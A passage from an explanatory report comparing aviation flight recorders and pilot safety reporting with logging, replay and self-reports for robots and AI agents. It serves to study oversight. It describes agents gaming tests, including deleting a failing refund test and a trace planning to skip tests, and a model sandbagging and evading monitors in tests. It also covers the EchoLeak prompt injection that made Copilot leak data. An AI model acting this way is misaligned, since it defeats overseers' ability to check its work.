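The geometry supports him. A normal three-degree path descends about 318 feet per nautical mile. The flight data show the aircraft 6,000 feet above the runway with about 20 miles left on the planned route, slightly below that path. It then turned early, which cut the distance to 14 miles and left it roughly 1,550 feet above the normal height of about 4,450 feet. At a ground speed of 180 knots, the crew now had to descend at nearly 1,300 feet per minute instead of 950, and an airliner descending that steeply is hard to slow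 down.

The captain's report prompts the airline to search a month of FOQA data for the same early turn, which it wouldn't have thought to do from one flagged flight. It finds the turn on 40 of 500 arrivals. Of those 40 approaches, 14 were unstable, compared with 9 of the other 460, which is a good reason to talk to the controllers. The airline might have sent the captain for more training and left the shortcut in use if he hadn't filed a report, but his report alone would have been one pilot's complaint about a controller.

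The report still makes the captain look better than the data does. He could have refused the shortcut, and he should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet. His expectation about 500 feet explains why he continued, but nobody can verify that he had that expectation at the time.

Real airlines face both parts of this problem. *Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots’ reporting rate*, by Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, cites research at Paris Charles de Gaulle during the pandemic. Traffic had fallen by 90 percent, but the proportion of atypical approaches, such as those flown too high or too fast, rose by 50 percent because controllers were offering shorter routes. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* draws on 195 safety reports from one airline and finds that variation arose mainly in controlling speed, setting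 up the aircraft for landing, managing the flight path and communicating with controllers.

After the software flags a flight, a safety team can call the pilot instead of waiting for him to volunteer an explanation. *Case Studies of Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Programs*, from the US business aviation association NBAA, describes a pilot who "happily briefed" colleagues about such an event at a safety meeting. This works only if pilots believe the company won't punish honest mistakes.

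### How often pilots report what the aircraft recorded

Nichanian and colleagues compared flight data with pilots' reports at a major European airline. Flight data monitoring had flagged 3,702 events in 123,140 flights between June 2019 and May 2021, and pilots had filed air safety reports about 398 of them, or 10.8 percent. These reports go to the airline, as ASAP reports do.

The airline had classified each event by the type of accident it could lead to, and the researchers used those classifications. In a runway excursion, an aircraft runs off the end or side of a runway.

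| Possible accident | Recorded events | Reported by pilots | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying into terrain | 307 | 55 | 17.9% |
| Loss of control | 895 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% |
| Runway excursion | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% |

Pilots filed 93 reports of collision risks and 101 of runway excursion risks, so an airline with only those reports would think the two were about equally common. In the flight data, runway excursion risks were 13 times as common as collision risks. They also had the highest average severity score, but the airline calculates the score differently for each type of event, so scores are only roughly comparable between types.

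Part of the contrast comes from the reporting rules. Pilots must report any order from the collision-avoidance system to climb or descend. Before the pandemic, about 63 of the 128 collision events (49 percent) were such orders, and pilots filed 71 reports on the 128 events. If they reported every order, as required, they reported only about 8 of the other 65 events, or 12 percent. That rate is close to the rates for terrain and loss of control in the same months, but still almost three times the rate for runway excursions.

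The researchers suggest that pilots recognise outside threats, such as another aircraft, more readily than problems in their own flying, such as descending too fast near the runway. They also cite earlier work on a "self-protection" effect, in which pilots report weather, procedures or equipment more readily than their own errors. This study can't distinguish between the two explanations. A pilot who didn't notice that he was descending too fast can't report it, and needs better feedback from the flight data. One who noticed may have thought it too minor or too embarrassing to report, and needs more confidence in how the airline will treat him.

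Severity made only some difference to how often pilots reported events. They reported 13.7 percent of events with scores below 25, 5.6 percent of those from 25 to 49, 11.2 percent of those from 50 to 74, and 19.9 percent of those in the highest group. About four out of five of the most severe events therefore reached the airline only through the data. The researchers attribute the relatively high figure for the mildest events to the collision warnings, which usually have low scores.

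The study began with events that software had flagged, so it measures only what the pilots' reports missed. It doesn't count hazards that pilots reported but the software could not detect, such as a confusing chart or a phrase that two people understand differently. ASRS exists largely to collect such reports. Reynard writes that pilots and others admitted human errors in more than 70 percent of the roughly 297,000 reports ASRS had received by the mid-1990s. So people will describe their own mistakes if they trust the recipient, though the percentage covers only those who chose to report.

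The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS reports to estimate distributions or trends, and recommends using them to identify hazards that deserve further study. At most, the counts show the minimum number of times something happened. doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, quotes ASRS's claim that its database gives definitive lower bounds, such as the 34,404 altitude overshoots reported from 1988 to 1994. "Definitive" is too strong for reports that nobody has verified, though it would take a great many false ones to make the minimum substantially wrong.

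The mistake that destroyed flight 514 still occurs, and pilots often don't report it. Honeywell analysed nearly 24.4 million flights between 2000 and 2015 and found 224 on which an aircraft heading for a runway descended so early that it triggered an automatic "pull up" warning. Pilots and controllers had not reported most of these events, according to a company summary quoted in 50SkyShades' *Hazardous airliner landings are rare, data show, but pilot reporting lags*. The crews climbed or corrected their paths in response to the warnings, but for most of the 224 flights, airlines had no account of why the pilots had thought it was safe to descend.

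## Flight recorders proposed for robots and AI agents

Honeywell could count those early descents because equipment on the aircraft had stored the data, but a robot that hurts someone may leave none. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an FDR, because without one investigators could not discover how or why a robot had caused an accident. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield says the recorder would keep a time-stamped log of the robot's internal state, its key decisions and samples of its sensor data. He wants the law to require such a recorder in all robots and some other AI systems.

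### The argument from aviation

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) develops the argument with an invented case. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders aimlessly. Her family wants to know whether the robot caused the fall and why it raised no alarm. They depend on the manufacturer's goodwill for an answer, and the manufacturer may not have the data.

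Air accident investigators use recorder data and interviews to establish what happened, why it happened and what to change. The researchers want the same process for social robots, by which they mean any robot that works among people. Accidents are more likely with a care robot than with a factory robot. Factory robots usually work inside cages with trained operators, while a care robot works in a cluttered home with someone who may have had little or no training.

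The 2017 and 2020 papers give the recorder purposes that can conflict. In 2017 Winfield and Jirotka called it essential for establishing accountability and responsibility. The 2020 paper praises aviation for keeping safety investigations separate from blame, so that people speak openly. Sensor data can serve both purposes, but interviews can't as easily, because a care worker may say less if her statement could be used to decide who pays.

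Privacy is another difficulty. *RAI Black Box*, a design guide from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, extends the idea to AI systems in general and lists the collection of sensitive data as its only drawback. Pilots objected to being recorded even at work, so this could be a serious problem in a home. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan for a staged accident with a care robot whose log was expected to include video and voice recordings from the flat of an 85-year-old woman.

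### The 2022 draft standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard with three types of record.

| Record | Number stored | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name and manufacturer, and a contact for the person responsible |
| Data data | One | How many robot data records there are, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest |
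| Robot data | As many as the storage holds | Sensor readings, movements, commands, replies and decisions |

When the storage is full, the recorder replaces the oldest robot data, as an FDR does. The draft suggests storing movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten, and user commands whenever they occur. Two seconds is a long interval, since a robot can bump into someone and roll away between readings.

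The movement fields include both the position the controller commanded and the position the motor reached. Investigators wanted the same pair of values for the Boeing 737's rudder. Comparing them would distinguish a bad command from a jammed wheel.

The standard also has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and records the reason as "obstacle detected". In the same record, two of its eight infrared sensors give higher readings than the other six. An investigator can therefore compare the reason with the sensor readings, which was impossible with the US Airways captain's explanation for leaving the flaps alone. This works best for a robot that follows simple programmed rules, because the recorded reason can be the condition that triggered the rule.

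But the reason is optional, and so are all the fields for sensors, movements and decisions. The draft requires little in a robot data record beyond times, a size and a checksum, so a recorder could comply without storing anything about the robot's behaviour. A fixed list of required fields is hard to write because robots vary more than airliners do. But the US rule for airliners solves a similar problem by requiring some parameters only where the aircraft already has the sensor, and the robot standard could do the same.

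Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder can't disturb the robot. The researchers also suggest the robot could use its log to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", though they admit in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident that the same research project staged at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker wore a powered exoskeleton, a frame that helps the arms lift. Its recorder was designed to store 12 values a second: muscle sensor readings, the resulting commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

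In the story, Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes alone. The exoskeleton stops responding, and a box falls on his face. Two investigators who had not seen the enactment or been told the story inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then examined the data.

| Question | Recorded data | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
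| Did Paul push Mike? | No arm movement at the time, but a fault had stopped the recorder from storing muscle sensor data | Mike said yes and Paul said no |
| Why did the box fall? | All values dropped to zero, which indicated a loss of power | Paul said the device stopped responding; the manager thought he was upset and had lost his grip |
| Why was Paul working alone? | Nothing | He had ignored the manager and had not waited for a new supervisor |

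The investigators learned from the interviews that there had been two accidents. Missing muscle data left them with low confidence about the first. Even complete data might not have settled what happened, because the recorder measured elbows, and Paul could have shoved Mike with his shoulder. On the second accident, the data supported Paul against his manager, who had a plausible theory that blamed the injured man.

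The investigators pointed out that a broken recorder could also produce a row of zeros, so the paper goes too far in calling the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss. They recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry that shows only that the robot is on and working.

They also wished they had read the data before the interviews, so they could have asked more specific questions. But reading the data first also seemed risky to them, because a data log is persuasive and shows only part of what happened. They found the data hard to interpret, and neither was an expert on exoskeletons.

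One staged accident is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a real case. The recorder's main success was revealing a power cut that its designers knew the team had planned. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had also co-written the 2020 paper. The unplanned sensor failure is more informative because it shows how easily a recorder can miss a crucial measurement.

### What investigators of software agents would need

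A software agent has no moving parts, but it produces more text than a robot does. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a way to decide which parts of that text an investigator needs. They were dissatisfied with existing databases of AI incidents, which rarely include logs because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions.

The scheme sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and its harness. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly. The researchers use this last label for visible faults in behaviour and do not claim that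 agents think as people do.

The information also comes in three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. An activity log includes the inputs and outputs of every component of the agent, such as a filter that screens incoming text, so it contains more than a transcript.

| Category | Information | Causes it can help reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The user's request and outside content, such as web pages | Contextual |
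| Activity logs | Records from the harness's components | System |
| Activity logs | Reasoning traces, and the model's responses and actions | All three |
| System documentation and access | Descriptions of the system and logs of changes to it | System |
| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors and the tool's state | Contextual |

The researchers apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that other researchers found in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Public accounts show that a malicious email was in the inbox and that the harness failed to filter it. They don't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user request or recognised the trick and complied anyway.

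These explanations require different fixes. If the model couldn't tell whose instructions it was reading, the harness could mark outside text more clearly. If it could tell and complied anyway, clearer marking would help little, and the developer might have to change the training. An investigator would start with the log to see what text reached the model, then look in the reasoning trace for signs of how the model treated it. However, a trace doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Microsoft's change logs would help show whether the patch addressed the right cause.

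An agent's log may lack some of the necessary information. If an agent works in a browser, for example, its log may consist of screenshots of web pages, which do not show that the user accepted a data-sharing policy the previous week or what was in the shopping basket beforehand. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the state of a tool before, during and after its use, where they can.

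### Retention, and customers whose data nobody stores

Activity logs contain private messages, passwords and company documents, so Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include redacted logs, along with the exact version of the model and a description of the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request.

The researchers suggest that developers store logs for a standard period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. They point to Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They would also keep logs longer where harm is more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

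Thirty days is much longer than the two hours that the voice recorder on Air Canada 759 could hold, but some harm takes even longer to notice. A coding agent could introduce a security hole that nobody exploits for a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers "zero data retention", under which they store nothing by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They suggest strict rules on who qualifies, which could reduce some incidents, such as misuse.

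Vetting customers is a weak remedy because, although it may keep out people with bad intentions, a well-intentioned hospital or bank can still receive an email like the one in EchoLeak. It would be better for such customers to keep their own logs. A customer that runs its own harness already handles the requests, tool calls and results, and could store them without leaving a copy with the model's developer. Investigators would then depend on the customer, which might have reasons to edit the log.

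### A chain of three entries

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The 2022 robot standard does not achieve this. Its checksum, a short number calculated from each record, catches accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

The usual solution begins with a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

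h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The example below uses the last three steps of the run in which the agent deleted the refund test. Someone later replaces "delete" with "open" in entry 2. The starting value, h(0), is fixed in advance. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Original entry | Original h(i) | h(i) recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undo the change | a41c | a41c |
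| 2 | Delete the refund test | 7be0 | c283 |
| 3 | Run the tests: 41 pass, 0 fail | 19d5 | 50f7 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain gets c283 for entry 2, which doesn't match the stored 7be0. If the person who changed the entry also replaces 7be0 with c283, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because h(3) depends on h(2). To hide the change, they would have to replace every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards.

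Someone who controls the whole log can do that, and the new chain will be consistent. But a copy of the last fingerprint, 19d5, kept where that person can't reach it, is enough to expose a change to any of the three entries.

The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If a faulty harness had recorded "41 pass, 0 fail" when three tests had failed, the false result would still have received a valid fingerprint. If the harness had never recorded the deletion, the remaining two entries would form a valid chain with no visible gap. An agent could also put false results into the log if it could alter a tool's output before the harness recorded it.

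In the Lion Air case, the Denpasar engineer's photograph of test readings is a similar example. A hash chain could have shown that nobody edited the photo afterwards, but the readings would still have come from the wrong aircraft.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder around such a chain and published it in September 2026. It stores eight kinds of information about each action. For the deletion of the refund test, they might look like this:

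| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes deleting the refund test |
| Policy evaluation | An automatic check allows it |
| Human approval | None |
| Execution | The exact command that ran |
| Effects | The test is gone |
| Context provenance | The files and results the agent had used, and whether it was working on a test system or the live one |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent and its tools |
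| Delegation provenance | No other agent had asked for this |

"Intent" here means only the proposed tool call. The recorder leaves out reasoning traces because their form varies between models, they raise privacy and ownership concerns, and a model's provider may forbid customers from logging them. These are good reasons to leave traces out of a record that companies may have to show each other in a dispute. But Ezell and colleagues consider the trace useful for finding every type of cause, and without it an investigator of the refund case would not see the words "probably out of date". A developer could keep the trace separately under stricter access rules, much as the NTSB publishes flight data but not cockpit audio.

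After every 100 events or so, the recorder combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. The operator can prove that an event belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying only seven other fingerprints. The recorder chains each root to the one before and publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. The events stay with the operator and can be encrypted separately, so that an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets the keys to only those three.

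The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions and added the protections one at a time.

| Tampering | Detected with hash chain only | With Merkle trees added | With roots on the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

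The chain failed in only one of ten cases, which involved the final event. Each event stores the fingerprint of the one before it, and no later event had yet stored the fingerprint of the last. Two versions of a log can each be internally consistent, so only the published roots revealed that there were two. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the program works as designed.

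The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which already takes about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The paper gives the added overhead as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those totals include plain logging. Either time is negligible next to the time most tool calls take. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices.

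They also planted failures in artificial logs and tried to find them again. A text search for automatic checks returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. This is an advantage in a log with thousands of entries, although the researchers wrote both the failures and the questions.

Most users won't need the blockchain. According to the paper, a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company checking its own agents. Two companies that trust the same outside service can use that service instead, perhaps more cheaply. The blockchain is useful when the companies are already in a dispute and never agreed on whom to trust. The researchers did not test their system against these alternatives.

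The paper lists six limits, the most important being that the log may be incomplete. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and nobody can tell from the log alone whether a batch is missing an event. An intruder who takes over the computer can also write false entries from then on. If the operator loses the stored events, the published roots prove that a log existed but not what was in it. The recorder misses anything that happens inside the model and anything agents communicate by other routes. When the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps running and its latest events are unprotected. An operator can also delay publication on purpose.

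The researchers suggest running the recorder's gateway on protected hardware that can prove which version of the program is running. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built this setup.

### NovaFabric

NovaFabric is open-source software with a wider range of functions. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes the October 2026 version as a "black-box recorder for AI agents". It stores each run as a directory of ordinary files, called a Run Capsule, and can export a signed copy for an auditor. It normally captures what the agent's program sends to models and tools, so it doesn't depend on what the agent's framework reports.

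NovaFabric protects a capsule with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. A signature ties the files to a key, but the checker still has to find out whose key it is. The software can therefore report that a capsule is intact but not trusted. The distinction is useful because an unaltered file from an unknown source may still be false.

The software also treats a finished capsule as untrusted. The agent's program can write to that directory while it runs, and it might leave a link there to another file on the computer. NovaFabric removes such links and records that it found them.

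By default, an error in the recorder does not stop the agent. The 2022 robot standard also puts continued operation first, which is usually right for a system that people depend on. However, the agent can then keep working after its recorder has failed, as Swissair 111 kept flying after its recorders stopped. For high-stakes actions such as moving money, an operator would do better to stop the agent when recording stops.

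The project reports 16,721 test functions, which check whether the code behaves as intended, not whether an investigator could use it to find the cause of an incident. The October document contains no new experiments and refers to an earlier paper for an evaluation. Since that evaluation, the project has extended the seal to cover file names and now verifies a timestamp before counting it. The author acknowledges that nobody has repeated the evaluation with these changes.

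### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It does not require the logs to be tamper-evident and, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, does not prescribe any cryptographic protection.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use. A system that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit usually qualifies, and an agent that repairs refund code normally would not. Article 12 requires the logs to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. It lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. These entries include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

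The US rule for FDRs instead lists every parameter. The European approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves developers to decide what a useful log contains. The harness that stored only the number of failed tests also had a log, but that log hid the deletion.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatic logs. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Six months is far longer than the 25 hours an FDR must hold. But because the duty covers only logs that the provider or deployer controls, when the provider stores nothing it helps only if the deployer has the logs.

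These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, these three articles do not require companies to keep such logs, though companies can do so voluntarily.

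### Running the model again

Once the inputs are stored, an investigator can give them to the same model and see what it does, which is called replay. According to Ezell and colleagues, replay requires the complete inputs, the exact version of the model, its settings, the harness code and the same software environment. Even with all of these, the model may act differently than it did the first time.

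One reason is chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score, z(i), and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over every possible token j

T is a setting called temperature. Suppose that just before the agent deleted the refund test, only two tokens were likely. One had a score of 2.0 and would have led the agent to ask the developer, and the other had a score of 1.6 and led to the deletion. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 60 and 40 percent, so a replay would more likely end with the agent asking the developer. At 0.5, they are 69 and 31 percent. Near zero, the software almost always picks the token with the higher score.

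The software makes this choice with random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Storing the seed lets an investigator repeat the same random numbers, but the scores can still change slightly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on how many other users' requests the machine is processing. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. If a run involves 1,000 choices and each has a 99.9 percent chance of coming out the same, the whole run repeats about 37 percent of the time.

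An agent's surroundings can also change between runs. A web page may have new text, and the company that runs the model may have updated or withdrawn it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore considers rerunning an agent a new experiment, not a reproduction. Replaying a run with live tools is also dangerous, because an agent that deleted a database might delete another one.

NovaFabric's mocked replay avoids this by supplying the recorded tool results instead of using the real tools. If the replay diverges from the recording, it ends with an error. This is sensible, because the log has no results for actions the agent didn't take. The method can therefore check a recorded path but can't explore a different one, which would require a safe copy of the original environment.

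Replays are more useful in large numbers. Suppose an agent leaks a file after reading an email with hidden instructions. An investigator replays the run 20 times with the email intact and 20 times without the hidden text. If the agent leaks the file 18 times in the first set and never in the second, the hidden text is very probably the cause. A model given only the stored inputs has no memory of the original run, unlike the pilots who flew flight 1549's approach in the simulator knowing that the engines were about to fail.

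But the number of leaks shows how the model tends to behave in that situation, not what it did in the original run. If the agent leaves the test alone in all 20 replays of the refund case, the original log is still the evidence that it deleted the test. The investigator would then have to consider whether the deletion was rare or whether some of the original input was missing from the log.

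## An agent's own account: reasoning traces and trained confessions

Logs and replays don't establish why an agent took a particular action, so anyone who wants to know usually has to rely on text that the model wrote. Models produce several kinds of such text, and each has a rough counterpart in aviation.

| Text from the model | When the model writes it | Closest aviation record |
|---|---|---|
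| Reasoning trace | During the work | Cockpit voice recording |
| Final report | At the end of the work | Logbook entry |
| Answer to a question about an earlier action | Whenever someone asks | Interview |
| Confession, a report on its own failings that training rewards for honesty | After its answer, on request | Voluntary report |

These pairings are useful only if the reasons for trusting the aviation record also apply to the model's text. Some do, but fewer than the resemblance suggests.

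### How far a trace resembles cockpit speech

A model writes its reasoning trace to help it do the task, before the outcome is clear, as pilots talk in flight to fly the plane. Neither is explaining events to investigators. This is the best argument for treating a trace like a cockpit voice recording.

A reasoning trace only has to be usable by the model that writes it, but pilots have to speak clearly enough for a colleague to act on their words, which also helps investigators. When the first officer of flight 1549 reported that he had put an engine switch back on, for example, the captain could hear him and object.

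A trace is also part of the computation that leads to the action, because a model takes in each word of it before producing the next. By contrast, Flight 1549 would have hit the geese whether or not the captain had said "birds". Researchers can test whether a model relied on its trace by changing the text, which they cannot do with a pilot's words. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. If such a change alters the answer, the model was relying on what it had written.

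In this respect a trace could be better evidence than speech. However, a model also does a lot of computation that never appears as words, and it may settle on an action without writing down what decided it. The refund agent may already have settled on the deletion before it wrote "probably out of date".

Training can also change what a model writes. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite a finding that developers who strongly penalise such reasoning can end up with a model that still behaves badly but hides the evidence. Pilots may also censor themselves, but they can tell a regulator so, as some did over the 25-hour recorders.

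An investigator may not get the full trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions that real developers had recorded with their agents. Only 670 sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and half of those passages were no longer than about 40 characters. The researchers think these passages were summaries rather than the reasoning itself.

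### Whether traces mention what influenced the answer

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested reasoning traces by adding cues to questions. Each cue, such as a professor's opinion, favoured one answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched to that answer, then checked whether the trace acknowledged the cue. The table shows some of the results for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

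| Cue | Model switched its answer | Trace acknowledged the cue, when the model switched |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 14.0% | 59.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 7.7% | 34.1% |
| Examples with wrong answers | 7.1% | 25.4% |
| Black squares as markers | 9.7% | 25.2% |
| "Are you sure?" | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The model acknowledged a professor's opinion much more often than a black square. It may have learned to write reasons that look good, since a professor's opinion is a respectable reason for changing an answer and a black square isn't. Or the squares may have influenced the model without it representing them as a reason at all. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but either way, an investigator should treat an influence mentioned in a trace as a good lead and not rule one out because the trace omits it.

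Because planted cues are artificial, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in ordinary answers instead. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. If it gives a plausible argument each time, something other than those arguments is probably determining its answer. The researchers found that reasoning models did better than other models but were "still not entirely faithful".

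Newer models can be harder to read than older ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its trace. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model card as calling the change "a substantial decrease".

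OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The drop is encouraging, but if the system that raised the flags relied partly on traces, some of it could come from traces that reveal less.

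Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times so the model can do more computation before it writes a word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. A cockpit voice recorder works as well in a new type of aircraft as in an old one, but the value of reasoning traces as evidence depends on how developers design and train each new model.

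### Asking the model afterwards

Suppose the developer asks the refund agent why it deleted the test. The model writes its answer from the text in its context, which includes her question, the log and perhaps the trace. A different model, given the same log in a new session, could answer just as convincingly. She would learn how a careful reader interprets the log, whereas a pilot in an interview can add what he saw and thought at the time.

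Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that if the original session is still open, the model may also be able to draw on internal values it calculated while producing the earlier text. They do not yet know how much this improves its account.

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" to mean knowing your own mental states in a way that other people can't. For example, you know whether you are hungry without watching how you behave, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains. Several experiments suggest that models have something similar, at least for some tasks.

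The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of how it behaved. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model did, which suggests it had information that its behaviour did not reveal. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that other researchers trained models into habits such as making risky choices, and that the models could describe those habits when asked.

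In another experiment in the survey, Lindsey added a pattern of internal activity, such as one corresponding to writing in capital letters, to a model while it handled a simple request. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model could sensibly describe the added concept in at least some trials. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's internal states at different positions without changing the visible text. The researchers identified internal components that affected whether the model reported a change and which position it named, so its reports depended on something other than the text.

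There is also good evidence against privileged access, some of it from models' reports of their own temperature, the setting that controls randomness. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Rather than introspecting, it was apparently judging the style of the sentence, which any reader could do.

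*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets out a fair test of whether a model has privileged access to its own states. One model writes a sentence and estimates its own sampling temperature, and another model estimates that temperature from the same prompt and sentence. If the first model has privileged access, its estimate should be more accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that Song and colleagues found no such advantage.

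*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, models predicted labels based on their own internal states, but simple classifiers given only the input did equally well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal states, but could not reliably distinguish it from manipulation of the input. This is consistent with the finding that internal changes affect a model's reports, because a model may detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what. Similarly, the data recorder on Lion Air 043 stored a general caution but not which light had come on.

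The review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. Even the favourable experiments tested whether a model could predict a hypothetical choice or notice an inserted pattern, whereas an investigator may need an agent to explain why it deleted a test an hour ago.

Questioning can also produce false admissions. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models 40 questions about each of four traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Meta's Llama 3.3 admitted to the traits in 31 of 160 answers, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so in one and four. Admissions to inventing citations may not all be false, since ordinary models sometimes do this, but they make up only eight of Llama's 31.

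*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a confession from a control model, which the researchers had given no hidden goal. The confession was specific and sounded alarming, but it matched no trait the researchers had planted in any model, and most of its details came from the wording of the question. If an investigator asks an agent whether it deleted a test to hide a failure, a yes may therefore be weak evidence that it did. Jordan's form for air accident witnesses avoids this problem by asking for an account "in your own words".

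A model's answer is still useful as a hypothesis. If the agent replies that a comment in the code made the test look obsolete, the developer can remove the comment and see whether the agent still deletes the test in replays. This experiment doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself.

### Training a model to confess

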